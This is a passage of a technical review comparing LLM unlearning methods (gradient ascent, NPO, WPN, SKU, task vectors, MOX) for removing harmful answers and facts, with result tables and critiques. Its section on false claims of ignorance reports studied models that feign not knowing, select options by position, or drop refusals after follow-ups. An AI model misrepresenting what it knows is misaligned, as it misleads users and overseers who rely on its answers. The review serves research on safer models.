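The test on the first Harry Potter novel is more informative, because ascent did collapse there. OPT-2.7B's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 16 to about 10⁷¹. Smoothing at r = −2 reduced this to 670,000 and raised accuracy on nine benchmarks from 36.7% to 45.3%, recovering most of the loss from the original 47.6%. But a model with a perplexity of 670,000 is still broken, and ascent with an ordinary KL anchor had a perplexity of 16.2. On Llama 2 7B, the best smoothed run had a perplexity of 11.5, compared with 47.3 under plain ascent, but the KL anchor again did better,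 with 9.4.

The forgetting scores in this test are hard to trust. At r = −0.2, smoothed ascent left OPT-2.7B with a perplexity above 10⁷² and still got a perfect forgetting score. Plain ascent, which broke the model just as badly, got one of the worst scores. The figures for plain ascent came from an earlier paper, so the two sets of scores may have been calculated differently.

On MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles, smoothing raised the model's score from 0 to 1.9 on the knowledge it was meant to keep, compared with 55.2 for the original model. Pang and colleagues count this as a pass because their criterion is any score above zero.

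### WPN, a contrastive loss tested on harmful prompts

*WPN* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) dealt directly with harmful answers. Its method, weighted positional N-pair learning, represents each response as a vector and trains the model so that its own response lies close to a harmless answer and far from harmful ones, rather than lowering the probability of any particular text.

To get the vector h for a response of S tokens, the method averages the network's last-layer vectors for the tokens, with weight i / (1 + 2 + … + S) on token i. Later tokens count more because they carry information about everything before them. Each training example has a harmful prompt, one harmless answer and up to five harmful answers. With F for the similarity of two vectors and τ for a scaling constant, the loss is

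L = − log [ exp(F(h, h₊)/τ) / ( exp(F(h, h₊)/τ) + Σ exp(F(h, h₋)/τ) ) ]

The bracket is a softmax, so the loss can never be negative, and it is near zero once the response is much closer to the harmless answer than to any of the harmful ones.

Chen and colleagues took 500 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF that had drawn a harmful answer from the original model, and trained for three passes. They compared WPN with ascent alone and with ascent plus KL on six models. The test prompts were unseen in training but had also drawn harmful answers, so the harmful rate before unlearning was 100%. The table also gives the average accuracy on nine benchmarks of language, common sense and science.

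| | Harmful, ascent | Harmful, ascent + KL | Harmful, WPN | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, ascent | Accuracy, ascent + KL | Accuracy, WPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 33.8% | 32.2% | 11.8% | 42.7% | 31.5% | 36.9% | 40.1% |
| OPT-1.3B | 33.1% | 8.4% | 3.2% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 44.6% | 48.7% |
| OPT-2.7B | 37.6% | 3.1% | 16.9% | 53.8% | 36.2% | 45.9% | 49.5% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 38.1% | 37.9% | 31.1% | 43.4% | 36.2% | 34.1% | 42.8% |
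| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 20.2% | 34.4% | 37.9% | 49.7% | 45.6% | 44.1% | 50.0% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 32.3% | 35.8% | 35.6% | 52.3% | 35.7% | 43.0% | 52.3% |

(The paper prints 48.1% for GPT-Neo-1.3B after ascent with KL, but the nine scores average 44.1%.)

WPN kept more general ability than either form of ascent in all six models, but it was not consistently better at stopping harmful answers. On the two larger GPT-Neo models, more than a third of its answers were still harmful, and on OPT-2.7B ascent with KL did far better. The harmful rates also make ascent look better than it was, since Chen and colleagues note that its harmless answers were often only repeated blanks.

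After gradient ascent, these models had lost much of their ability, yet a fifth or more of their answers were still harmful. The average scores understate the loss because most of the nine benchmarks are multiple choice, where guessing earns a fair score. LAMBADA requires the model to predict the last word of a passage, and OPT-2.7B's score on it fell from 64.4% to 0.1% after ascent alone. Adding the KL anchor raised the score only to 28.7%, while WPN kept it at 57.8%.

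The comparison gives WPN an advantage in data. WPN learns from a harmless answer to every prompt, whereas gradient ascent uses only the harmful answers. Where the data set had no harmless answer, other safety-trained models wrote one. The paper does not test ordinary fine-tuning on the harmless answers, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from the contrastive loss.

### Where newer comparisons place these methods

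NPO's lead from 2024 has not held up. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on the 10% task, using Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the main comparison, on the 1-billion-parameter model, none of the 14, including NPO, reached a forget quality of 0.05, and the best was about 0.001. The table shows three of the methods. "Remaining knowledge" averages four measures of how well the model still reproduces the answers it should forget, so lower is better.

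| | Remaining knowledge | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ascent with training on normal data | 0.357 | 0.470 |
| NPO | 0.296 | 0.300 |
| SimNPO, a variant that does not use the original model | 0.533 | 0.594 |

NPO forgot somewhat more than anchored ascent but reduced utility more. On the 8-billion-parameter model, anchored ascent collapsed and ascent alone diverged within tens of steps, so the earlier diagnosis of ascent still holds. Yin and colleagues also argue that because NPO's gradient shrinks as the model forgets, further training can easily bring back the forgotten answers.

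Their results also show a weakness in forget quality, since a model can resemble the retrained one on this test and still be almost useless. When they added a loss of their own to two variants of NPO, forget quality rose to 0.27 and 0.79, well past the threshold, but utility was only 0.07 and 0.04.

Results from Pang and colleagues suggest that a bounded loss alone does not prevent collapse. On MUSE-News, NPO without an anchor scored zero on the knowledge to keep, as ascent did. With an anchor it scored 40.5, but its score on the knowledge to forget fell only from 63.9 to 54.6. Slowing the ascent weakens forgetting, and *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) also found in its gradient analysis that ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO does.

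Yin and colleagues tested 14 methods, but not label-smoothed ascent or WPN. For harmful prompts, the evidence for WPN still comes only from the six small models in its own paper.

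## What the model says instead, and whether the old answers return

Gradient ascent and NPO both aim to make a recorded response very unlikely. The 2023 experiments showed that a model can still give other harmful answers after training has done this. The old response may also still rank so high among the model's possible responses that a little further training brings it back.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* separates three possible results of unlearning: the model stops producing the unwanted text under ordinary prompts, its internal representations of the content weaken, or it becomes equivalent to a model retrained without the data. A low probability for the recorded response shows, at most, that the model has stopped producing that text. The survey concludes that ascent leaves the representations largely intact, and that none of the methods it covers makes a model equivalent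 to a retrained one.

### Where the lost probability goes

As in the earlier three-token example, most of the probability that one output loses goes to the most likely of the other outputs. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* calls this the squeezing effect, a term from Ren and Sutherland (2025), who studied fine-tuning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* adds that the effect grows stronger as the unwanted output becomes less likely. The update then also moves probability from the remaining outputs to the most likely one.

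Gradient ascent keeps distorting a model after the unwanted token has almost disappeared. Suppose that token has a probability of 0.0001 and three others have 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. An ascent step of size 1 on the logits changes these three to 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07. After five steps they are 0.97, 0.026 and 0.004. Nearly all of the leading token's gain comes from the other two, because the unwanted token had so little probability to begin with.

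*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* reports an experiment in which researchers made a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters unlearn 20 of TOFU's invented authors. After gradient ascent, the model had perfect scores on the standard measures of forgetting, but it answered a question about one author's parents by repeating the word "always". After NPO, it answered a question about another author's working language with "She mainly writes in English." This was the fact it should have forgotten, even though the probability of the recorded answer, a longer sentence, had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06.

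To test whether such paraphrases were typical, the researchers collected alternative answers from the original model and sorted them by probability into the top 20%, the next 40% and the rest. A language model then judged how close each answer was in meaning to the recorded one. The most likely alternatives were the closest, and the NPO model's answers scored only slightly below them, much closer than a retrained model's answers. During training, the most likely alternatives gained probability under both methods. They kept it under NPO but lost it under gradient ascent as the model collapsed. NPO's gentler updates therefore leave the model able to express the old fact in other words.

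Unlearning can also spread probability over many tokens instead of producing a single dominant output. *ReLearn* (2025) examined the most likely tokens before and after unlearning. In a Llama 2 model with several likely tokens, NPO made the second most likely token the most likely, while ascent suppressed one leading token after another until the probability had moved to random tokens. In a Gemma model with one dominant token, the probability spread more evenly over random tokens. The logit formula accounts for the difference, because alternatives that are about equally unlikely gain about equally.

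These experiments concern facts. For harmful responses, the result depends on what else the model was likely to say. A base model may replace one insult with another, but a safety-trained model already gives refusals a substantial probability, so ascent on its harmful answers might mostly strengthen the refusals. Sweeney's experiments suggest that this is not a safe assumption, because ascent on secrets severely weakened refusals about the same projects.

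*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* proposes suppressing the likely alternatives too. One version of its method lowers the probability of the model's top few tokens at each position along with the recorded token. Another samples the model's own confident answers and adds them to the forget set. On the 20 authors, the sampling version had a combined score for forgetting and usefulness of 0.61, compared with NPO's 0.58, with 1 billion parameters, and 0.64, compared with 0.63, with 8 billion. These gains are small, and the score includes the truth ratio, which the paper criticises as misleading. The gain was clearer when a 7-billion-parameter model unlearned hazardous knowledge. Accuracy on the biology questions was near chance with either method, but accuracy on general knowledge, which was 58% before unlearning, was 54% with the new method and 44% with NPO. A developer who applied the sampling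 version to harmful prompts would need to filter the samples, or training would also suppress any harmless answers the model had begun to give.

### Indirect questions

A model that fails a direct question about a fact can also still use that fact to answer another question. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built questions of six logical forms from single facts and measured how much accuracy fell on each form after unlearning. For example, a question might ask which continent a person's country is on instead of asking for the person's nationality.

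In Llama 3.1 8B, ascent removed 72% of the model's accuracy on direct questions but only 33% on elimination questions, which require ruling out alternatives. NPO removed 72% and 31%. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, both methods removed less than 30% on direct questions and less than 8% on elimination questions. Elimination questions may be easier to answer without knowing the fact, since they narrow the choice. Indirect questions also did not always reveal more retained knowledge than direct ones. On questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence, ascent removed 89% of the Llama model's accuracy.

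### False claims of ignorance

If a model has lost some knowledge, the most useful answer to a question about it is a plain "I don't know". In May 2026, *Unlearners Can Lie* included this in a definition of honest unlearning. The model must stay useful on material to keep and still express its knowledge of it. It must have lost its knowledge of the forgotten material, acknowledge the gap, and hold to that answer when someone rephrases the question. An answer about forgotten material counts as dishonest if it confidently restores the old content, invents a substitute, or abandons an earlier refusal after a mild follow-up. The definition does not require any intention to deceive.

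The study used multiple-choice questions that test knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Its main model was Zephyr-7B, and it repeated many of the tests on a second, 8-billion-parameter model, which the paper calls Llama 3 in one place and Qwen 3 in another. For ascent and NPO on Zephyr, the researchers downloaded models that others had already put through unlearning, so the results partly reflect the settings those people chose.

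To test whether a model would indicate that it didn't know the answer, the researchers added a fifth option, E, which read "I don't know". They then replaced that text with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. A model that chose E because it lacked the knowledge should then have stopped choosing it. The table shows the second model's results. "Declined" is the share of open questions that the model refused or said it could not answer.

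| | Correct on hazardous biology | Declined | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the irrelevant sentence | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.1% | 5.9% | 12.1% | 2.4% | 63.8% |
| Ascent with an anchor | 27.8% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 46.2% |
| NPO | 27.7% | 0.2% | 71.0% | 71.1% | 50.6% |
| SimNPO | 28.4% | 0.0% | 57.2% | 57.2% | 55.8% |

The NPO model chose "I don't know" on 71% of the questions, but it chose the sentence about California just as often when that was the extra option, so it was selecting the option's position rather than its meaning. It also almost never declined to answer an open question, which confirms this. On Zephyr, anchored ascent and NPO both preferred option E in the same way. When the researchers moved the extra option to random positions, the two models chose "I don't know" on 19.7% and 19.2% of questions and the irrelevant sentence on 17.9%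 and 17.7%, close to the 20% expected from a model that always picks E. On the second model, however, anchored ascent hardly ever chose E.

*Unlearners Can Lie* attributes the false admissions to the two losses, which training can satisfy by raising the logits of irrelevant tokens. The first token of the answer, which determines the chosen letter, had extremely low entropy after ascent and NPO. Nearly all the probability lay on a few tokens, as the squeezing effect predicts. The paper's appendix wrongly claims that NPO's loss grows without limit as ascent's does. NPO's loss approaches zero as the response becomes unlikely. The entropy measurement does not depend on that claim, but it does not explain why the favoured letter was E.

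On Zephyr, much of what the study calls dishonesty was collapse. Compliance with formatting instructions fell from 99% to zero under both anchored ascent and NPO, and correct answers to open questions about the world fell from 1,591 to 53. Two other variants also scored exactly 53, which suggests that the scoring credits some fixed output on the same 53 questions. Models in this state could hardly have said that they did not know something.

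The proposed remedy, ReVa, starts from a model unlearned by RMU, a method that scrambles the network's internal activations on hazardous text. The researchers record the model's activations on 20 unanswerable questions, just before it begins to reply, and average them. They then train the model to produce activations close to that average on the forget set. On Zephyr, the share of open questions that the model declined rose from 1.4% after RMU alone to 60.9%. The share fell to 45.4% after one follow-up question and, in a longer test, to 25.5% by the fifth round. General knowledge stayed within one percentage point of the original. Without RMU first, ReVa had almost no effect, and even with it the model rarely chose "I don't know" in the multiple-choice test.

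The study tests dangerous knowledge, which is closer to harmful behaviour than facts about invented authors are, but removing knowledge is still a different aim from stopping harmful behaviour. Someone who wants a model to stop giving dangerous help does not need it to be ignorant, because a model that knows how to help can honestly refuse. When the researchers trained the second model to refuse without removing any knowledge, it still chose the correct option on 70.7% of the questions, which they count as a failure to forget. For a developer concerned with behaviour, it is more serious that the model declined only 15% of open questions and that only 35% of those refusals held after a follow-up.

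### How close the old answer stays

Unlearned answers can also return when a model is trained further. Researchers call this relearning, and they usually test for it by training the unlearned model on a small part of the forget set and then asking about the rest. Relearning can also be unintentional. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found that training on unrelated subjects such as chemistry could undo the unlearning of business questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* proposes rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that the unlearning depends less on one sentence pattern.

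In July 2026, Yin and colleagues offered an explanation based on how far the correct answer trails its nearest competitor. For each token of a recorded answer they define

margin = log p(correct token) − log p(most likely other token)

The margin is positive if the model still ranks the correct token first. The researchers measure it at the point in each answer where the model is least certain, then average over the answers. They use that point because even a model that never learned the fact can easily predict ordinary connecting words.

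On TOFU's 10% task, a retrained model with 1 billion parameters had an average margin of −4.01, so the correct token was typically about one fifty-fifth as likely as its strongest competitor. Unlearning with 14 methods left margins between −2.33 and −0.14. NPO's was −2.03, which makes the correct token about an eighth as likely as its strongest competitor. Across three model sizes, 41 of the 42 unlearned models had higher margins than the retrained model, a pattern Yin and colleagues call the margin cliff. The exception was anchored ascent on the 8-billion-parameter model, which had collapsed.

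A loss such as NPO, whose gradient shrinks as the old answers become less likely, can stop unlearning too early because the anchor still opposes it. Normal data share words and phrases with the forget set. On this task, they contain about 44% of the distinct word pairs in the questions and answers to forget. Making the old answers less likely therefore also disturbs normal answers, which the anchor counteracts. Eventually NPO's gradient only balances the anchor's, and more training does not move the model further.

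NPO's push also depends on the probability of the whole response, so it can fade while individual tokens remain likely. Suppose the anchor's opposing push is a tenth as strong as NPO's initial push, and NPO's constant b is 0.1. The two balance when the response's probability has fallen to about 10⁻¹³ of its original value. If the fall is spread evenly over 50 tokens, each token keeps 55% of its probability, so a token that began at 0.95 would still have 0.53 and remain the model's first choice. In practice the fall is uneven, and once a few tokens have become very unlikely, the push on all the others fades too.

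The paper's theorem is weaker than this account may suggest. It assumes that the anchor keeps the correct token's odds above some minimum, and shows that the margin must then stay above the retrained model's. The paper gives reasons to expect such a minimum for losses whose push fades, but only assumes it for anchored ascent, whose push does not fade. The measured margins are therefore better evidence for the cliff than the theorem is.

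### Relearning after 14 methods

Yin and colleagues trained each unlearned model on 20 of the 400 questions in the forget set and tested it on others. They measured the overlap in wording between its answers and the recorded ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then tried to move the margins past the cliff with margin calibration, a short extra round of training that any of the 14 methods can precede. For each token it adds the loss

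(1/κ) log(1 + exp(κ(m − m_ref)))

where m is the current margin, m_ref is the retrained model's margin and κ is 5. The strength of the push depends on the gap between the margins, not on the token's probability. It is almost at full strength when m is 2 above the target, half strength at the target, and below 1% when m is 1 beneath it. A KL anchor on unrelated instructions limits the damage elsewhere, and the original unlearning loss keeps running.

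The table gives results for the 1-billion-parameter model. Lower overlap means less relearning.

| | Margin before calibration | Overlap after relearning | The same, with calibration | Utility with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent with training on normal data | −2.33 | 0.429 | 0.158 | 0.109 |
| NPO | −2.03 | 0.348 | 0.246 | 0.211 |
| RMU | −1.22 | 0.471 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| SimNPO | −0.59 | 0.458 | 0.025 | 0.179 |
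| Average of all 14 | | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Calibration reduced the overlap for all 14 methods, and in every comparison with other model sizes, other forget sets and a set of news articles. Without calibration, seven variants of NPO, several of them designed to resist relearning, averaged 0.41, which was worse than NPO itself.

Calibration reduced average utility from 0.27 to 0.11, measured the same way before and after. Among the larger models, 11 of the 14 methods stayed within three percentage points of their earlier scores on a broad test of general knowledge. But calibration also overshot its target. The average margin ended about 31 below the retrained model's, so these models did not resemble one that had never learned the facts. Some may have resisted relearning because they were damaged. For instance, RMU's utility was zero after calibration.

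The overlap score adds to the uncertainty because answers about invented authors repeat words from the questions and follow similar patterns. Even a model that never knew the facts would therefore score above zero after training on 20 examples. The main comparison does not include a retrained model given the same extra training, which would show how much of the 0.41 came from returning facts. Low scores after calibration could also be partly due to a model losing the usual phrasing as well as the facts.

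### A push that fades and a push that does not

Yin and colleagues excluded plain ascent from the 14 methods because they compared where training settles, and plain ascent never settles. Its margin keeps falling as the model collapses, and a low margin reached this way is not useful evidence of whether the model resists relearning.

The push therefore eventually wrecks the model if it never fades, but the old answer is easy to restore if the push fades early. Calibration makes the push fade at a chosen margin to avoid both problems, but it does not fully avoid them, because the model still loses utility.

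Anchored ascent only partly fits this pattern. Its push does not fade, and its margin was the lowest of the 14 uncalibrated models at the smallest size, yet it relearned more than NPO did. Yin and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.91 between margin and relearning at that size, but this seems to include the calibrated models, whose margins are far lower. For the 14 uncalibrated models alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.60. The margin therefore only partly predicts relearning, and a lasting push is not enough on its own to make forgetting durable.

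The evidence for this conflict comes from facts with a known correct answer. A harmful prompt has no single correct token from which to compute a margin, and other harmful answers could return even if the one being measured stays unlikely. Testing for harmful behaviour would require counting harmful answers before and after further training, much as He and colleagues did with models they had trained to misbehave.

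## Learning the harmful behaviour first and subtracting it

Gradient ascent eventually ruins a model because its updates don't shrink as training continues, whereas those of ordinary gradient descent get smaller as the model learns. Some researchers therefore use descent to train a copy of the model on the unwanted text, then subtract the resulting change in weights from the original model.

### Subtracting a change in parameters

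The idea comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tune a model on a task and record how much each parameter changed. The list of changes is a task vector:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_original

Adding τ to the original parameters gives the fine-tuned model. Subtracting it should give a model that is worse at the task:

θ_new = θ_original − λτ

The scaling coefficient λ sets the size of the move, and Ilharco and colleagues chose it on held-out validation data.

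"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" aims to make GPT-2 Large less toxic by fine-tuning it on highly toxic online comments, then subtracting the resulting change in weights, a vector, from the original model. A classifier then judged 1,000 texts from the edited model. The table compares this method with gradient ascent, with fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, and with using a random vector of the same size.

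| GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 16.4 |

The random vector had no effect, so the result depends on the direction of the change, not only its size. The test is easy, however, because the original model was rarely toxic and perplexity on Wikipedia text is a weak measure of how well a model answers questions.

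### How a shared ability can disappear with the harm

Suppose a model has two parameters. Parameter a affects only harmful answers, while b affects every step-by-step explanation, harmful or not. The logit of a harmful answer is a + b, the logit of a good answer to a normal question is b, and the function σ from the NPO loss turns each logit into a probability. In the table, each copy learns the harmful answer equally well, and subtraction with λ = 1 then lowers that answer's probability to 0.27.

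| | a | b | Harmful answer | Good normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Copy trained only on harmful answers | 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| After subtraction | −1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Copy held close to the original on normal answers | 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| After subtraction | −2 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Copy pushed away from the original on normal answers | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
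| After subtraction | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

Training only on harmful answers raises both parameters, because raising either one makes those answers more likely. Subtraction then removes some of the model's general ability to explain things. If an anchor keeps the copy's normal answers unchanged during training, only a changes, and subtraction leaves that ability intact.

*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) removes the shared part after training instead. It compares a toxicity vector with vectors from other models and subtracts only what is unique to toxicity. Accuracy on control tasks fell more slowly as the comparison included more vectors.

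### The two stages of SKU

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, apply subtraction to harmful answers. They call their method Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning (SKU). Its first stage trains a copy of the model with three losses:

L_GD = Σ L(y_fgt | x_fgt)

L_RD = Σ (1/k) Σ L(y_other | x_fgt)

L_PD = − Σ Σᵢ KL(p_original ‖ p_copy) at token i of y_nor

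θ ← θ − ε₁ ∇L_GD − ε₂ ∇L_RD + ε₃ ∇L_PD

The second stage subtracts the change with a fixed coefficient of 1, which gives θ_original − (θ_copy − θ_original).

L_GD trains the copy on the recorded harmful answer to each prompt. L_RD trains it to answer the same prompt with k harmful answers taken from other prompts. In the earlier violin example, the copy would learn to reply both with "Tell him he is hopeless" and with an insult recorded for a question about cooking. Subtraction should then make both replies less likely. Gradient ascent on the recorded answers alone can miss replies like the second.

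The purpose of L_PD is less clear, because the paper's explanation conflicts with its equations. Liu and colleagues say L_PD pushes the copy's normal answers away from the original's, so that subtraction reverses the effect. But in the equations, the minus sign in the loss and the plus sign in the update cancel, so training keeps those answers close to the original's.

The equations make more sense than the explanation. In the earlier approximation, ½ F δ², the KL divergence on normal data is the same for shifts of δ and −δ. So if a copy has drifted on normal prompts, subtracting its shift produces a model that has drifted about as far the other way. Leaving out L_PD raised the perplexity of normal answers by between 1.0 and 5.6, as expected if the term limits this drift.

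### Reruns of ascent at SKU's settings

Liu and colleagues tested SKU on OPT-2.7B and on Llama 2 7B and 13B. They took harmful and normal data from the same sources as the 2023 experiments. They also ran plain ascent, ascent with random mismatch, a plain task vector trained on the harmful answers, and fine-tuning on safe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF.

GPT-4 was given 21 labelled examples and judged whether each response was harmful. It was told to count a response as harmful if it answered the harmful prompt, gave instructions for some other harmful act, or contained offensive words in otherwise random text. Blank responses counted as harmless. Perplexity is measured with a GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia text, and similarity is the average BLEURT score between the edited and original models' responses.

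| | Harmful, trained prompts | Harmful, unseen prompts | Perplexity, normal | Similarity, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B, original | 54% | 58% | 31.5 | 0.85 |
| Safe fine-tuning | 18.5% | 16.5% | 24.0 | −0.90 |
| Task vector | 29.5% | 23.5% | 37.6 | −1.43 |
| Ascent | 1% | 1% | above 1,000 | −1.98 |
| Ascent + mismatch | 3.5% | 4% | above 1,000 | −1.69 |
| SKU | 3% | 4% | 25.5 | −1.30 |
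| Llama 2 7B, original | 57% | 55% | 19.8 | 0.85 |
| Safe fine-tuning | 52% | 51% | 15.8 | −0.85 |
| Task vector | 35% | 39% | 72.2 | −1.34 |
| Ascent | 2% | 1% | above 1,000 | −2.12 |
| Ascent + mismatch | 3.5% | 5% | above 1,000 | −2.00 |
| SKU | 3% | 3.5% | 24.9 | −1.21 |
| Llama 2 13B, original | 55.5% | 56.5% | 19.5 | 0.87 |
| Safe fine-tuning | 53% | 51% | 14.4 | −0.88 |
| Task vector | 37% | 38% | 26.4 | −1.25 |
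| Ascent | 1% | 1% | above 1,000 | −2.02 |
| Ascent + mismatch | 5% | 4.5% | above 1,000 | −1.92 |
| SKU | 3% | 4% | 24.3 | −1.20 |

The paper describes 100 test prompts of each kind. One judgement per prompt could not produce a rate such as 3.5%, so the researchers must have used more responses or averaged several runs.

The rates of harmful answers agree with those of Yao and colleagues. On the two models that both groups tested, at most 5% of answers were harmful after either form of ascent, although the groups used different judges.

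Yao and colleagues judged normal answers to be about as good as before, but the reruns produced text that was close to gibberish. The 2023 paper reports no perplexity for normal answers, and it uses the best similarity score among several pairs of responses, while the rerun averages the scores. These differences in scoring alone are unlikely to explain the gap, because plain ascent on Llama 2 7B scored −0.69 in the first study and −2.12 in the rerun, where perplexity was also above 1,000.

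The training settings probably explain more of it. The rerun of plain ascent had no anchor, whereas Yao and colleagues used one. Liu and colleagues also list one set of settings per model, shared by SKU and the baselines, so they apparently did not tune ascent separately. On OPT-2.7B, the learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the value Yao and colleagues used in 2023.

This does not explain why ascent with mismatch collapsed on Llama 2 7B. That run had an anchor, and its learning rate was ten times lower than in 2023. Its forget weight was five times the anchor weight, compared with twice in the earlier run, which may partly explain the collapse. The reruns show that ascent can wreck normal answers at settings that suit SKU, but not that it does so at every setting.

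On Llama 2 7B, plain gradient ascent cut the rate of harmful answers on trained prompts to 5% in the first 200 steps. The next 800 steps lowered it only to 2%, while the perplexity of normal answers kept rising steeply.

SKU stopped nearly as many harmful answers as gradient ascent and still wrote fluent text. Its similarity scores were much lower than the original model's 0.85, but the original was probably compared with its own responses, and even safe fine-tuning scored below −0.8. There is little evidence that the model stayed useful, because perplexity and similarity do not measure whether answers are correct, and the paper includes no benchmark of general ability. The paper also does not test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, though the 2026 comparison in the next section tests SKU on reworded requests.

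### Whether the shuffled answers add variety or only strength

Without L_RD, SKU's harmful rate on trained prompts rose from 3% to 25.5% on OPT-2.7B, 28.5% on Llama 2 7B and 34.5% on Llama 2 13B, only slightly lower than the plain task vector's rates. Liu and colleagues conclude that the copy has to learn a variety of harmful answers before subtraction can remove them.

Another possible explanation is the size of the parameter change. A copy of the model can learn one recorded answer per prompt almost perfectly, after which the gradients become small. It can never fit a changing set of shuffled answers, so training keeps changing its parameters. SKU subtracts the whole change, so a larger change means a stronger edit.

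The effect of training length is consistent with this. On Llama 2 7B, SKU's harmful rate was 44% when the copy had trained for 200 steps and 3% after 1,000. Ilharco and colleagues found that, in image models, a task vector points in nearly its final direction early in training. If the same is true here, most of the later steps only lengthened the vector. Subtracting the plain task vector with a coefficient of 2 or 3 would have been a simple test, but Liu and colleagues do not report trying it.

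### Memorising the forget set and extrapolating away from it

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, argue that it is not. Their method, model extrapolation (MOX), trains a copy to memorise the forget set while a KL anchor holds its predictions on normal data in place:

L_mem = average L(forget set) + average KL(p_original ‖ p_copy) on normal data

It then moves the original model away from the copy:

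θ_forget = θ_original + α(θ_original − θ_copy)

At α = 1, this formula is the same as SKU's. It is also very close to gradient ascent. If the copy takes a single step of plain gradient descent, then θ_copy = θ_original − η∇L, and extrapolating with α = 1 gives θ_original + η∇L, which is exactly one step of gradient ascent.

The two methods differ from the second step on. Ascent computes each new gradient on the model it has already damaged, where the gradient is larger, while MOX computes it on a copy that still works, where the gradient is smaller. In the earlier three-token example, 100 steps of ascent lower the unwanted token's logit by about 99. In MOX, 100 descent steps raise it by only about 3, so extrapolating with α = 4 lowers it by about 12.

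### What the theorem on collapse covers

Huang and colleagues call a model collapsed on a set of texts if it gives the same token a probability near 1 in almost every context. They also propose a broader measure, the average KL divergence from the real distribution of next tokens to the model's. This measure is a poor test of collapse on a forget set, because a model that has successfully forgotten the recorded answers will also have a high divergence.

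Their theorem says that a model trained by gradient descent on such a set converges without collapsing. It assumes that

- the loss is never negative;
- the gradient changes smoothly, by at most a constant L_s times the distance moved;
- more than one next token is possible in each context;
- the gradient is small only where the loss is close to its minimum L* (formally, ½‖∇L‖² ≥ μ(L − L*) for some positive μ, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition).

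In the proof, a learning rate η of at most 1/L_s ensures that every step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L‖². Because the loss is bounded below, the gradient shrinks to zero, and by the last assumption the loss then approaches its minimum. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's distribution equals the real distribution, which varies, so the model has not collapsed.

The proof covers the copy but gives no bound on the behaviour of the extrapolated model, which is the one the developer will use. Its assumptions are also strong. Large networks may not satisfy the last one, and in a forget set with one answer per prompt, most contexts have only one recorded next token.

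One variant of MOX reintroduces gradient ascent. To make the final model give a fixed reply such as "I don't know the answer", it trains the copy to make that reply less likely, so that extrapolation makes the reply more likely. The theorem does not apply to that part of the training.

### Results against ascent and NPO

Huang and colleagues tested MOX on forgetting facts. They used Llama 2 7B and MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles, and measured how well the model could recite the articles it was meant to forget, answer questions about them, and answer questions about the articles it was meant to remember.

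| | Recitation | Knowledge to forget | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ascent + training on normal data | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| Ascent + KL anchor | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 |
| MOX, α = 1 | 27.7 | 29.4 | 55.6 |
| MOX, α = 2 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 55.2 |
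| MOX, α = 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 |
| MOX, α = 8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 49.5 |

MOX removed the model's knowledge of the articles and preserved nearly all its other knowledge. Neither anchored form of gradient ascent did both. The comparison with NPO is less fair because it uses NPO without an anchor. In experiments by Pang and colleagues, NPO with an anchor preserved most of the other knowledge.

The task vector's failure is puzzling because MOX at α = 1 uses the same subtraction and adds only an anchor. The anchor alone should not make forgetting so much stronger, so the two runs probably differed in other settings.

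On TOFU, MOX's advantage is much smaller. With Llama 2 7B and α = 4, MOX reached a forget quality of 0.063, compared with 0.054 for the method of Yao and colleagues, 0.014 for ascent and 0.007 for NPO. If these figures come from the 1% task, the difference between MOX and the method of Yao and colleagues is meaningless, because it is smaller than the smallest possible change in the result of a single test. Ascent had not collapsed either, with a utility of 0.633 compared with 0.635 for the original model. MOX did reproduce the retained answers more exactly, with an overlap of 0.97, compared with about 0.90 for ascent and NPO.

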